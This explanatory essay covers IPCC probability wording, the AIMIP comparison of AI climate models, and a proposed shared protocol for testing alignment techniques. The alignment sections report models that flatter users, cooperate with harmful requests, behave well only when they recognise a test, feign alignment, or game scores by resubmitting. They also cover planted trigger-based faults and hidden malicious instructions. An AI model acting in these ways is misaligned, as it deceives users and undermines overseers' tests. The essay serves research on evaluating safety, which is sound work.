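| 1995 | There is a discernible human influence on global climate | "balance of evidence suggests" | none |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the last 50 years' warming | likely | 66–90% |
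| 2007 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | very likely | above 90% |
| 2013 | Human influences together caused more than half of the warming from 1951 to 2010 | extremely likely | 95–100% |
| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | "unequivocal" | none, stated as fact |

In 1995 the IPCC had the first fingerprint studies and little idea how far to trust simulated natural variability. By 2001 it had a longer temperature record and new estimates of that variability, and simulations driven only by the sun and volcanoes could not reproduce the recent warming. By 2007 researchers had found human influence in the warming of the oceans and of every continent except Antarctica, and had resolved much of the dispute over satellite temperatures. The 2013 report drew on more observations and a new generation of models, and its best estimate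 of human-caused warming since 1951 was about equal to all the warming observed over that period. By 2021 the Earth had warmed further, and the estimate of human-caused warming still closely matched the observed warming.

The IPCC could drop the qualifier "extremely likely" in 2021 partly because it made a weaker claim than in 2013. It stated only that people have warmed the planet, which is easier to establish than that they caused more than half of the warming. Its 2021 report gave a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C for human-caused warming. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that people caused no warming is below 1 in 10,000, while the chance that they caused less than half of the warming is about 2 or 3%. On these rough figures, the 2013 claim would still have been "extremely likely" in 2021.

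### From several lines of evidence to one phrase

The 2021 finding on equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) shows how a team chooses its wording. Forster and colleagues, who wrote the chapter, had the same three lines of evidence as the review by Sherwood and colleagues, plus emergent constraints. All were compatible with a value near 3°C. The guidance allowed them to give a probability because the evidence was plentiful and largely consistent.

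They then chose 2.5 to 4°C as the "likely" range, which was slightly wider than the review's 66% range. If the review's result were a bell curve, the wider range would have about a 73% chance of containing the true value, slightly more than "likely" requires.

The team gave each end of the "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C its own level of confidence. It had high confidence in the lower end, because several lines of evidence count against a low sensitivity, but only medium confidence in the upper end, because it could not rule out higher values. Strictly, this departs from the 2010 note, which reserves likelihood terms for findings held with high confidence. But it is more informative than either scale alone, because planners can see which end of the range is more likely to move.

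### How readers understand the words

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether the public reads these words as the IPCC intends. The study recruited 223 volunteers, 60% of them students, through a University of Illinois newsletter. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and moved a slider to show what probability they thought each sentence meant. One group saw only the words. A second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

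The medians below compare the two groups that saw no numbers in the sentences with the two that did.

| Word | IPCC definition | Without numbers | With numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the extreme terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, and a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Having the table of definitions available helped only slightly. Printing the numbers in the sentence cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. Readers' own range for "very likely" was typically 23 percentage points wide when the sentence included the IPCC's range, and 11 points wide when it included a narrower one.

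The result for "very unlikely" probably exaggerates the problem. To balance the test, the researchers rewrote four sentences, and three of them contain a double negative, such as that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. Someone who loses track of the negatives will give a high number for reasons unrelated to the phrase. Also, when the median answer is on the boundary of a definition, about half the readers fall outside it, even if many miss by only a few points.

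A larger study in 2014 used a broader sample. It collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages, with each respondent reading eight sentences (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). In every sample, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers beside the words again brought estimates closer to the intended meanings, and it made interpretations more similar across languages.

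Budescu recommends printing a range every time and changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage, without overlaps. He and his colleagues worked out new boundaries from American answers and checked them on British and Australian ones. About 40% of those answers fitted the new definitions, against 26% for the IPCC's. Some of the gain comes from widening the extreme bands, which makes them easier to hit, but a wider "very likely" would also give readers less information about what the authors know.

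Other organisations have removed the overlaps. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the IPCC's scale with those of the European Food Safety Authority, where "likely" means 66 to 90%, and NATO, where it means 60 to 90%. An official who reads all three will therefore find "likely" defined in three different ways.

Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that IPCC authors disagreed about the 2014 study. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason for change, because delegates from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and none had seriously objected. A lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, since people who read a word differently usually assume everyone reads it the same way. However, delegates spend days discussing the text with its authors, so the experiments on the public may overstate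 the delegates' confusion. The IPCC still defines its terms in a footnote or box instead of beside each use.

### Two scales that look alike

In 2007 both scales had numerical definitions, and authors sometimes treated them as interchangeable. The Working Group II summary said in one sentence that human-caused warming had "likely" had a discernible influence on many physical and biological systems, and stated this with "high confidence" in another. Readers could not tell whether these were separate findings.

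The IPCC removed the numbers from its confidence scale in 2010, but people still attach probabilities to it. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* treats "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not", although Mastrandrea and colleagues say that nobody should interpret confidence as a probability. The paper recommends that the IPCC routinely use "more likely than not", because courts use that standard and the phrase means the same in everyday speech. Authors who report only findings that are at least 66% probable leave out some that could decide a lawsuit. But a report full of claims that are only slightly more likely than not to be true would contain many that later prove wrong.

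The scales also make it hard to compare one assessment with the next. In 2007 the IPCC called a large, abrupt change in the Atlantic's overturning circulation this century "very unlikely", meaning a probability below 10%. In 2021 it had "medium confidence" that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. The second statement is clearly less reassuring, but readers can't tell by how much because it gives no probability. Changing scales was still reasonable if the IPCC no longer trusted the models enough to calculate a probability.

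### Outcomes with no agreed probability

This rule has a drawback for events that are improbable or poorly understood but would do great damage. Authors with little evidence cannot give a likelihood, and the 2010 note tells them to report low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern. Moss and Schneider had warned that a range that leaves out surprises misleads readers unless authors say how probable the omitted values are. The 2007 sea-level range, which excluded faster ice flow, had a caveat but no probability for the omitted values.

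The 2010 note asked authors to say more about extreme outcomes, and the 2021 assessment did so through storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how a particular chain of events could unfold, with no probability attached. The IPCC used one to explain how unstable ice sheets could raise sea level by nearly two metres by 2100, and others to describe the effects of warming above its "very likely" range. Economists can't use a storyline to calculate expected damage because it has no probability, but engineers can still use it to check whether a flood barrier would survive or could be raised later.

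### Have past statements proved well calibrated?

Statements are well calibrated if they come true as often as their wording implies. At least 90% of the outcomes the IPCC calls "very likely" should therefore happen. This is hard to check because many of the statements are about 2100 or about quantities, such as ECS, that nobody can observe directly.

The overlapping bands also make the test one-sided. "Likely" covers everything from 66 to 100%, so if 95% of "likely" statements came true, the IPCC would have followed its definition despite being too cautious. The test can detect only overconfidence, and doing so takes many cases. Suppose that 20 "very likely" statements can be checked. If such statements come true 90% of the time, the minimum the term allows, there is only a 4% chance of five or more failures, so that many would be suspicious. But if they come true only 80% of the time, the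 chance of five or more failures is still just 37%, so the test would usually miss the overconfidence. Statements that rest on the same models tend to fail together, which makes the test weaker still.

The evidence is therefore a handful of cases. The 2007 claim about the Himalayan glaciers was given a very high likelihood and was wrong, but the error came from not checking a source. The next assessment did not uphold the 2007 finding that drought had "likely" increased since the 1970s. One such reversal does not count against the scale, because the scale allows up to a third of "likely" statements to be wrong.

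A better test is the IPCC's 2013 judgement that the average temperature of 2016–2035 would "likely" be 0.3 to 0.7°C above that of 1986–2005, barring large volcanic eruptions. The IPCC set the range lower than the models' results suggested, partly because the models had recently shown more warming than was observed. The first ten years averaged nearly 0.6°C above the 1986–2005 baseline. If warming continues at its present 0.27°C a decade, the second ten will average more than 0.8°C above that baseline, and the whole period about 0.7°C, the top of the range.

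Research on experts in general gives some reason to be cautious about the IPCC's stated confidence. Moss and Schneider cite many experiments in which people were right less often than their stated confidence implied, though some psychologists blame the artificial tasks. Weather forecasters and bookmakers, who judge similar events repeatedly, do much better. IPCC authors may wait decades to learn whether they were right, and they work in groups, which tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

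## What happened when AI climate models were compared in the same way?

The climate models behind the IPCC's assessments contain equations that anyone can inspect, even if some of their formulas are rough. Several research groups have recently built climate models with few such equations or none. These are neural networks, the same kind of system that alignment researchers study. They learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, and nobody can tell from those values what rules they follow. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reported the first shared test of these models. The test used the design of AMIP, in which every group runs its atmosphere model over the same observed sea temperatures.

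### How a learned climate model works

Most of these models repeat one learned step. If x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t and f is the network, a typical step is:

x(t + 6 hours) = x(t) + f(x(t))

Developers train f on past states of the atmosphere, usually from a reanalysis. They compare each prediction with what happened next and adjust the network to reduce the error. To simulate a climate, they feed each prediction back in as the next starting point, so a 46-year run takes about 67,000 steps.

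AI climate models are attractive because they are fast. ACE2, a network from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), runs about 130 times faster than a physics-based model of similar resolution and uses about 700 times less energy. These figures come from *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026), a review partly written by ACE2's developers.

AI climate models are trained to predict the weather a few days ahead at most, but climate researchers need accurate statistics over decades. When Ai2 measured both during ACE2's training, the version with the smallest short-range error did not necessarily have the most accurate climate. ACE2's developers therefore checked each stage of training with eight five-year simulations.

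### Eight models under one protocol

Nikolay Koldunov and Christian Lessig proposed the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) in late 2024, and Ai2 led its first phase. Six groups submitted eight models. The groups could design their models freely but could train the learned parts only on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2014. The organisers kept 2015 to 2024 for testing.

Each group ran its model five times from October 1978 to the end of 2024, with the same monthly sea temperatures and sea ice, and saved the output in CMIP's format. The organisers also asked for runs with the sea surface 2°C and 4°C warmer everywhere. Nobody knows the correct answer for those runs, but physics-based models indicate what is plausible. For comparison, Henn and colleagues used one run of the atmospheric part of CM4, a physics-based model from the American laboratory GFDL. That run ends in 2014, so it could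 not be a benchmark for the test decade.

One submission, DLESyM, broke the training rules. The University of Washington and NVIDIA entered it exactly as they had already published it, trained on data from January 1983 to June 2016. That period covered 18 of the 120 test months, including the strong El Niño of 2015 and 2016. The training data also included a satellite record of outgoing heat, although the rules allowed only ERA5. Henn and colleagues kept the model in the comparison and reported the dates. They noted that it had not used the first four years of the permitted data, and warned that it might have gained some advantage in the test decade, but did not estimate how much. Any advantage matters much less for the runs with warmer seas, because no group had training data for those conditions.

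### Why the organisers barred carbon dioxide

The groups could not give their networks the concentration of carbon dioxide or of any other pollutant that warms or cools the planet. Carbon dioxide has risen steadily, so its concentration indicates the date. A network could learn that a major El Niño came when the concentration was about 365 parts per million, as it was in 1997 and 1998, and reproduce that event without learning anything about how the atmosphere works.

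The sea temperatures still carried some of the same information, because the oceans warmed as carbon dioxide rose. A referee in the journal's review record for *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) calls this a "back-door" and says that, in their experience, AI models work just as well with it as with carbon dioxide itself. But an earlier version of Ai2's model, which received carbon dioxide as an input, reproduced the observed warming, while the AIMIP version, ACE2.1, fell well short of it. Henn and colleagues think the missing input is probably the reason, which would mean that the earlier version took part of its warming trend directly from the carbon dioxide input.

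### Results for the recent climate

Most of the AI models matched the average climate of 1979 to 2014 better than CM4 did. The best had roughly half CM4's error in quantities such as near-surface air temperature (Henn 2026, *Introducing AIMIP*). The comparison favours the AI models because their developers trained them on ERA5, the same data Henn and colleagues scored them against, whereas GFDL did not tune CM4 directly to ERA5.

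The networks also reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño, usually with slightly smaller errors than CM4. They mostly underestimated day-to-day variation, typically by 2 to 10%, while CM4 often overestimated it. But most of the models that simulated daily rainfall made it too variable in wet regions.

The models differed more clearly on long-term warming. Most underestimated it to some degree, even over the years they had trained on. In the test decade, NeuralGCM, DLESyM and the two ArchesWeather models followed the observed warming fairly well, while the other three fell behind it.

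The table shows the average error in land temperature, where a minus sign means too cold. The figures come from *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026), a later reanalysis of the same runs. The last column summarises what Henn and colleagues found with warmer seas. The table omits the lower-resolution version of NeuralGCM, which shares its core with NeuralGCM-HRD.

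| Model and group | Method | Error, 1979–2014 | Error, 2015–2024 | Land when seas are warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD (Google) | Equations for air flow, learned formulas for the rest | +0.07°C | −0.08°C | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM (Washington, NVIDIA) | Network, six-hour steps | −0.19°C | −0.40°C | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather (ArchesWeather group) | Network trained on daily averages | +0.14°C | −0.07°C | Warms, but no more than the sea |
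| ArchesWeatherGen (ArchesWeather group) | The same, with random variation added | +0.16°C | −0.18°C | Warms, but no more than the sea |
| ACE2.1 (Ai2) | Network, six-hour steps | +0.09°C | −0.60°C | Cools in many places |
| cBottle-1.3 (NVIDIA) | Network that generates separate snapshots | +0.09°C | −0.65°C | Cools in many places |
| MD-1.5 (Maryland) | Network, one-month steps | −0.47°C | −1.15°C | Cools in many places |

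Regions that are too warm and regions that are too cold can cancel out in this kind of average, so a small figure does not mean that a model is accurate everywhere. The same measure ranges from −0.86 to +2.82°C for five physics-based models over 1979 to 2014.

### Results with warmer seas

The global surface warmed by less than 1°C between 1979 and 2014, so a sea surface 2 or 4°C warmer everywhere is far outside the training data. In physics-based models, the air over the ocean then warms by about as much as the water, and the land warms more, partly because dry ground has less water to cool it by evaporation.

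NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM came fairly close to this pattern. The two ArchesWeather models warmed but showed no extra warming over land. ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 warmed too little over the ocean and cooled over land, which is physically implausible. Rainfall responses also varied widely, although most models simulated more rain in the tropical belts where winds converge, as CM4 did.

This was hard to predict from the scores for 1979 to 2014. ACE2.1 and cBottle had an average land error of 0.09°C in those years, almost the same as NeuralGCM-HRD's 0.07°C. The test decade was more informative, because the error of the three models that later cooled the land shifted by about 0.7°C towards cold between the two periods, compared with 0.15 to 0.34°C for the others. But ArchesWeather had the smallest average error of all in the test decade and still missed the extra warming over land. With only seven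 models, some of them closely related, the pattern could also be partly coincidence.

The design of the models explains only some of the differences. NeuralGCM keeps the physical equations for air flow, and its success fits the idea that known physics helps a model in unfamiliar conditions. But DLESyM did about as well without those equations. ACE2.1 is based on ACE2, which has built-in rules that conserve the total mass of air and balance the atmosphere's moisture budget, yet the land still cooled in ACE2.1's simulations.

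Henn and colleagues also considered a technical explanation. The networks need a sea temperature at every grid point, including those on land, so each group had to decide what to enter there. The ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 teams used values that stayed fixed when the sea warmed. ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM combine sea temperatures with other surface information, so they need no invented values. Each approach produced both better and worse results, so the choice cannot be the whole explanation.

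DLESyM's developers estimated the missing values over land from the nearest seas to the east and west, and added the extra 2 or 4°C to those estimates too. The network also receives a map of land and sea, which makes it more likely to ignore the estimates but does not guarantee that it will. Some of DLESyM's realistic warming over land may therefore come directly from the extra heat added to the estimates.

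### What outsiders found in the same data

Because the groups had published their runs in a common format, other researchers could analyse them without asking for help. PCMDI, the laboratory office that ran the original AMIP, has put up a prototype page of plots, *AIMIP*. Landsberg and colleagues, who were not part of AIMIP, compared five of the networks with five physics-based models from CMIP's sixth phase.

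The networks' monthly land temperatures differed less from one another than those of the physics-based models, with a variance between models of 0.73 squared degrees compared with 2.18. This is partly because all the networks had learned the seasons from ERA5, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. With the sea 2°C warmer, the variance among the networks rose from 0.73 to 1.42, although the uncertainty ranges of these two figures just overlap.

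That increase understates the disagreement. Landsberg and colleagues first subtracted each model's own average, so the figures reflect differences in seasons and year-to-year swings but not in average warming. They also left out cBottle and MD-1.5 because those models vary far too little from run to run. ACE2.1's five runs also drifted apart when the sea was warmer.

The networks produced milder extremes too. The threshold for the hottest 1% of months on land was more than 1°C lower in the networks than in the physics-based models, mostly because the networks simulated weaker seasons. Developers train many networks to minimise squared error, which can contribute to milder extremes. Suppose that tomorrow is equally likely to be 10°C or 20°C. A forecast of 10°C has a squared error of 0 or 100, which averages 50, while a forecast of 15°C always has a squared error of 25. Training therefore favours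 15°C, even though tomorrow will not be 15°C.

The physics-based models are an imperfect standard here. Compared with ERA5, the networks' range of temperatures was somewhat too narrow, but the physics-based models had a larger error in the other direction, with a range that was too wide.

AIMIP's independence was limited. Ullrich and colleagues had recommended that a trusted independent party regularly compare learned and physics-based models. In AIMIP, Brian Henn of Ai2 both trained Ai2's entry and evaluated all the models. His published results put his own model among the weakest on warming, which counts against favouritism, and anyone can repeat the analysis. In June, after the AIMIP paper had entered public discussion, the journal's editor objected that its code and data were not in permanent archives and warned that peer review could not continue until they were. He accepted the archives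 in late July. In October the second referee recommended publication without changes, and the paper was still under review in November.

### Skill and physical reliability

Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, a white paper that has not been peer reviewed, argue that forecast skill and physical reliability are separate properties and that existing benchmarks measure only skill. When a physics-based model makes an error, its developers can try to trace it to a particular assumption. A neural network may instead rely on a correlation, and this won't affect its benchmark score while the correlation holds. For example, a network could forecast ozone pollution well from temperature alone, because the two usually rise together, and then fail when wildfire smoke or a change in emissions changes that relationship.

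Kelp and colleagues also cite the real case of Aurora, a large network that Microsoft trained on weather data and then adapted to air pollution. Aurora forecasts individual pollutants skilfully up to five days ahead, but its forecasts do not preserve the chemical relationship between nitrogen oxides and ozone, even though it had the data needed to learn that relationship. Kelp and colleagues recommend changing one input at a time and checking whether the forecast responds as physics requires. AIMIP's runs with warmer seas are a test of this kind.

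Ai2 has used such tests to find a fault in one version of ACE2. It trained this version on simulations of the recent past by SHiELD, a physics-based model, this time including carbon dioxide as an input. When Ai2 then ran the network with observed sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level, the network produced unrealistically little warming. This suggests that it had wrongly learned to link warming from the sea to carbon dioxide.

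Another version learned from simulated climates that had fully settled at one, two and four times today's carbon dioxide. It reproduced a climate with three times as much, which was not in its training data, including the heaviest rainfall. But when the researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, its atmosphere reached its final hot state within about 90 days, while the simulated ocean below had hardly begun to warm. This violated conservation of energy. In the training data, a large amount of carbon dioxide had always come with a warm sea, so the network had no examples that separated their effects.

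The researchers then added simulations in which carbon dioxide varied at random while the sea warmed. The retrained network separated the two effects better, even in combinations held out of its training, and it needed about 25% fewer training examples than either earlier version. The researchers could do this only because a physics-based model can simulate combinations that have never occurred on Earth. Beucler and colleagues point out that such tests show how closely a network matches its reference model, so if SHiELD's clouds respond wrongly to warming, the network will learn the same error.

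## Could alignment techniques be compared under one protocol?

AIMIP's six groups tested very different neural networks under the same experimental design. Nobody has done the same for alignment techniques. A team usually tests its own technique on models and measures it chooses itself.

Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none mentioned an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the main result. Four were about training models on human ratings, three about deliberately provoking bad behaviour, two about the inner workings of models and one about robustness. Nine of the ten discussed their remaining uncertainties.

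The sample is only ten papers, and Navaie classified them alone. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with an independent check runs from 0 to 27.8%. Even if a quarter of all alignment papers had one, a sample of ten would contain none about 6% of the time. The count also misses replications that came out after the original paper. The pilot suggests independent checking is not routine, but it can't show how rare it is. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second reader, is under way.

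No alignment project appears to have modelled itself explicitly on CMIP. Navaie cites climate ensembles, but as an example of how to represent uncertainty, not of how groups can run the same experiment. But companies and governments have tried parts of the idea.

### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that develop language models (neural networks that generate text), ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its external safety filters so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

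*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude, Anthropic's model, played the user in more than a thousand long conversations, and Claude also scored the results. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong.

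OpenAI (2025) found that Claude followed a developer's instructions well when a user contradicted them. It was worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting prompts designed to make it break its rules. On questions that can lead models to invent facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two models refused less often and invented facts more often.

Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. One of OpenAI's tests reused difficult prompts that people had found by attacking particular models, and the other models may have different weak points. The results therefore mix differences between models with differences in how well each test suited them.

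The exercise also compared finished models, which OpenAI and Anthropic had trained on different data with different methods, so nobody could tell from a better score for o3 which alignment technique had caused it. OpenAI concluded that future tests need more standardised software. Bowman and colleagues expected that publishing the tests would often achieve more than closely coordinated exchanges, which take a lot of organising.

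### Joint tests by government institutes

A network of government AI institutes, founded in 2024, has come closer to a shared protocol. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the network now has ten members. In the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run or retrain.

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the institutes' scores on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than 5 percentage points. The teams compared their code and found that they had extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on how much the model could write. After they matched these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

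For a reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for the model. The British score was 73.3, Singapore's was 77.5 and the American one was 82.7. The American team had let the model reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the instructions. If three laboratories had each tested a different alignment technique using its own instructions, a gain of 9 points could have come entirely from the instructions.

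The second joint test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents, meaning models that use tools to complete tasks in several steps. In one part, testers gave two open-weight models cybersecurity problems, with ten attempts at each. One model became less accurate as the testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes output more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the text the models could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes.

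Some failures came from problems with the test setup rather than the models' ability. A keyword search found signs of test-computer faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one problem named a file that did not exist, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

The other part of the exercise tested agents for fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. Two other models judged the agents, and in Farsi they disagreed with human annotators on 22% and 27% of the tasks. A model can also do well on a safety test because it is less capable. The agents seemed better in Farsi than in English at resisting malicious instructions hidden in files, but the Canadian team that analysed these results thought they were just worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

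In these exercises, as in the 1980s comparison of radiation codes, laboratories found that their methods gave different answers to the same problem. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reports that the network has since reached a preliminary consensus on good practice for automated tests. But the institutes compared ways of measuring models, not techniques for changing them.

### Automated researchers and 28 people

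Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared techniques in an experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They studied ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and the leaking of private information. For each fault they chose a small open-weight model and measured its behaviour on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They then asked five copies of Claude to find ways to retrain the model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and Claude had up to 48 hours to improve its methods.

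They scored a method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed:

gap closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

If a model scores 0.6 before retraining and 0.9 after, the method has closed 75% of the gap to a score of 1 (0.3/0.4). Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Claude had to write a description of each method before seeing its result, so it could not change the description afterwards. Chen and colleagues also withheld one benchmark from Claude to test whether the improvement was general.

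For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and trained each one three times from different random starting points. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. Claude's top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults.

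The comparison favours Claude, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Claude could see a score and try again, while the researchers had one attempt. Claude's result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it really was. An error of that size is too small to explain the gap on deception, but it could change the order of two similar methods. The experiment is stronger evidence that many quick attempts beat one careful attempt on a known benchmark than that Claude has better ideas.

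Still, every method for a given fault started from the same model and had the same limits and tests. Neither the companies' exchange nor the institutes' exercises achieved this. The main difference from CMIP is that one team designed the tests, implemented the human ideas and judged the results. Claude also wrote the winning methods and checked them for rule-breaking. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so other groups could repeat the work.

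### A worked protocol

An alignment counterpart to AMIP could combine this design with the practices of the climate projects. The version below is hypothetical. CMIP runs different climate models through the same experiment. An alignment protocol would compare techniques instead, so it would test each one on the same language models, just as AMIP gives every climate model the same sea temperatures.

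| Part | Climate counterpart | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Three open-weight models with planted faults | AMIP's sea temperatures, CMIP's forcing data | Every technique faces the same problem |
| Untreated control | Pre-industrial control | Shows how the model behaves if nobody intervenes |
| Fixed computing time | None (AMIP's free computer time is closest) | Stops the richest group from winning by training longer |
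| Five random seeds | Historical runs from several starting points | Separates the technique's effect from luck |
| Hidden faults | AIMIP's withheld decade and warmer seas | Tests the technique on problems its designers have not seen |
| Common results format | CF conventions and the CMOR program | Lets one program analyse every submission |
| Public archive | Earth System Grid Federation | Lets outsiders find mistakes |

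The organisers would train the faults into the models. One model might give wrong answers about medicines whenever the user claims to be a nurse, and another might reveal a password when a particular phrase appears. Such faults can be hard to remove. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which several standard training methods together failed to remove a planted fault that appeared only in response to a certain trigger.

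Each group would submit a program that takes in a model and returns a retrained one, with a description written before the group had seen any results. It would also submit the outputs of all its runs on the published faults, including the failures. Testing three models with four published faults each and five seeds per fault would take 60 runs. At half an hour per run, as in Anthropic's experiment, this would take 30 hours on a single processor, which a university group could afford.

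The organisers would then run the program themselves on models with hidden faults. This would stop a group from training on part of the test data, as one did in AIMIP. Choosing the seeds in advance would also stop groups from rerunning the program to get a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 automated attempts for cheating, and 26 of those had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score by chance.

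Any extra training can weaken a fault, so besides the untreated control, the organisers would train a copy of each model on ordinary text for the same length of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden fault appears in 60% of test conversations with the untreated model, in 50% after ordinary training, and in 12, 15, 18, 20 and 20% after the five runs of a new technique, an average of 17%. The technique seems to reduce the fault's frequency by 72% compared with the untreated model (43/60), but by 66% compared with ordinary training (33/50).

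A technique would have a positive result if it beat ordinary training on the hidden faults in all three models, by more than the variation between seeds, without making the models less capable. The result would be confirmed once a second group ran the archived program and got similar figures. If a technique worked only on the published faults, that would be a useful negative result. When Chen and colleagues let Claude optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

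The organisers would also have to specify the temperature, the length limit and the method for extracting answers, given how much such choices affected the institutes' scores. But Seah and colleagues recommend tuning some settings separately for each model, because models respond to them differently. Groups could therefore submit results at both the common settings and the best settings they had found on the published faults. After publishing the hidden faults, the organisers would need new ones for the next phase, since later groups could train on the old ones.

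### Techniques with the same weakness

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, including a sudden jump in AI capability, a model that pretends to be aligned, and tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Three of the techniques, which train a model on human ratings, another AI's ratings, or a weaker model's judgements, are easy to add to current training. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions.

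Whether techniques fail together matters because developers hope to combine them, so that one works when another fails. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the combination still fails 10% of the time. Climate models that share an error have the same problem.

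They based their list of weaknesses on argument rather than experiment, and they call it exploratory. Their table and text are inconsistent about iterated amplification, a technique in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs. The table marks it as having no problems with deception or collusion, but the text suggests that it may have both.

A shared protocol could replace some of this judgement with measurement. Suppose the archive held results for 100 hidden faults and two techniques had each missed 20 of them. If their failures were unrelated, about 4 faults would be missed by both. If they had missed the same 15, the correlation between their failures would be 0.69, and using both techniques would leave 15 faults undetected instead of about 4. The organisers can calculate this because they know which faults they planted, whereas nobody knows the true value of climate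 sensitivity.

The archive would also show when many submissions were versions of one idea. In Anthropic's experiment, 98% of Claude's methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of its methods for reducing power seeking trained the model to prefer some answers to others. A hundred such entries would count as only a few independent ones. But tests on deliberately introduced faults cannot show whether techniques would fail together after a sudden jump in capability, because nobody can create such a jump for a test.

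### Models that recognise a test

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that signs that a model recognised it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. A technique could therefore get a high score by teaching a model to behave well only when it recognises a test.

Planted faults help a little, because the organisers know the fault is there and can tell that the test isn't working if the untreated model hides it. They can also record how often a retrained model mentions being tested, and reject techniques that increase the rate. Chen and colleagues applied a similar rule in their experiments with larger models. However, a model that recognised the test without mentioning it would still pass. This objection has no complete answer yet.

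### Stronger systems

The small models in Anthropic's experiment had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Future systems may be far larger and fail in ways that small models cannot. Organisers could run each technique on a series of model sizes and check whether its effect shrinks as the models grow. Chen and colleagues found that their selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but they warn that some failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, which tests of this length would miss.

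In AIMIP, models' scores on the recent climate poorly predicted how they behaved over warmer seas. Alignment tests would likewise need to include conditions well outside those the techniques were designed for, and good scores on familiar conditions should carry little weight.

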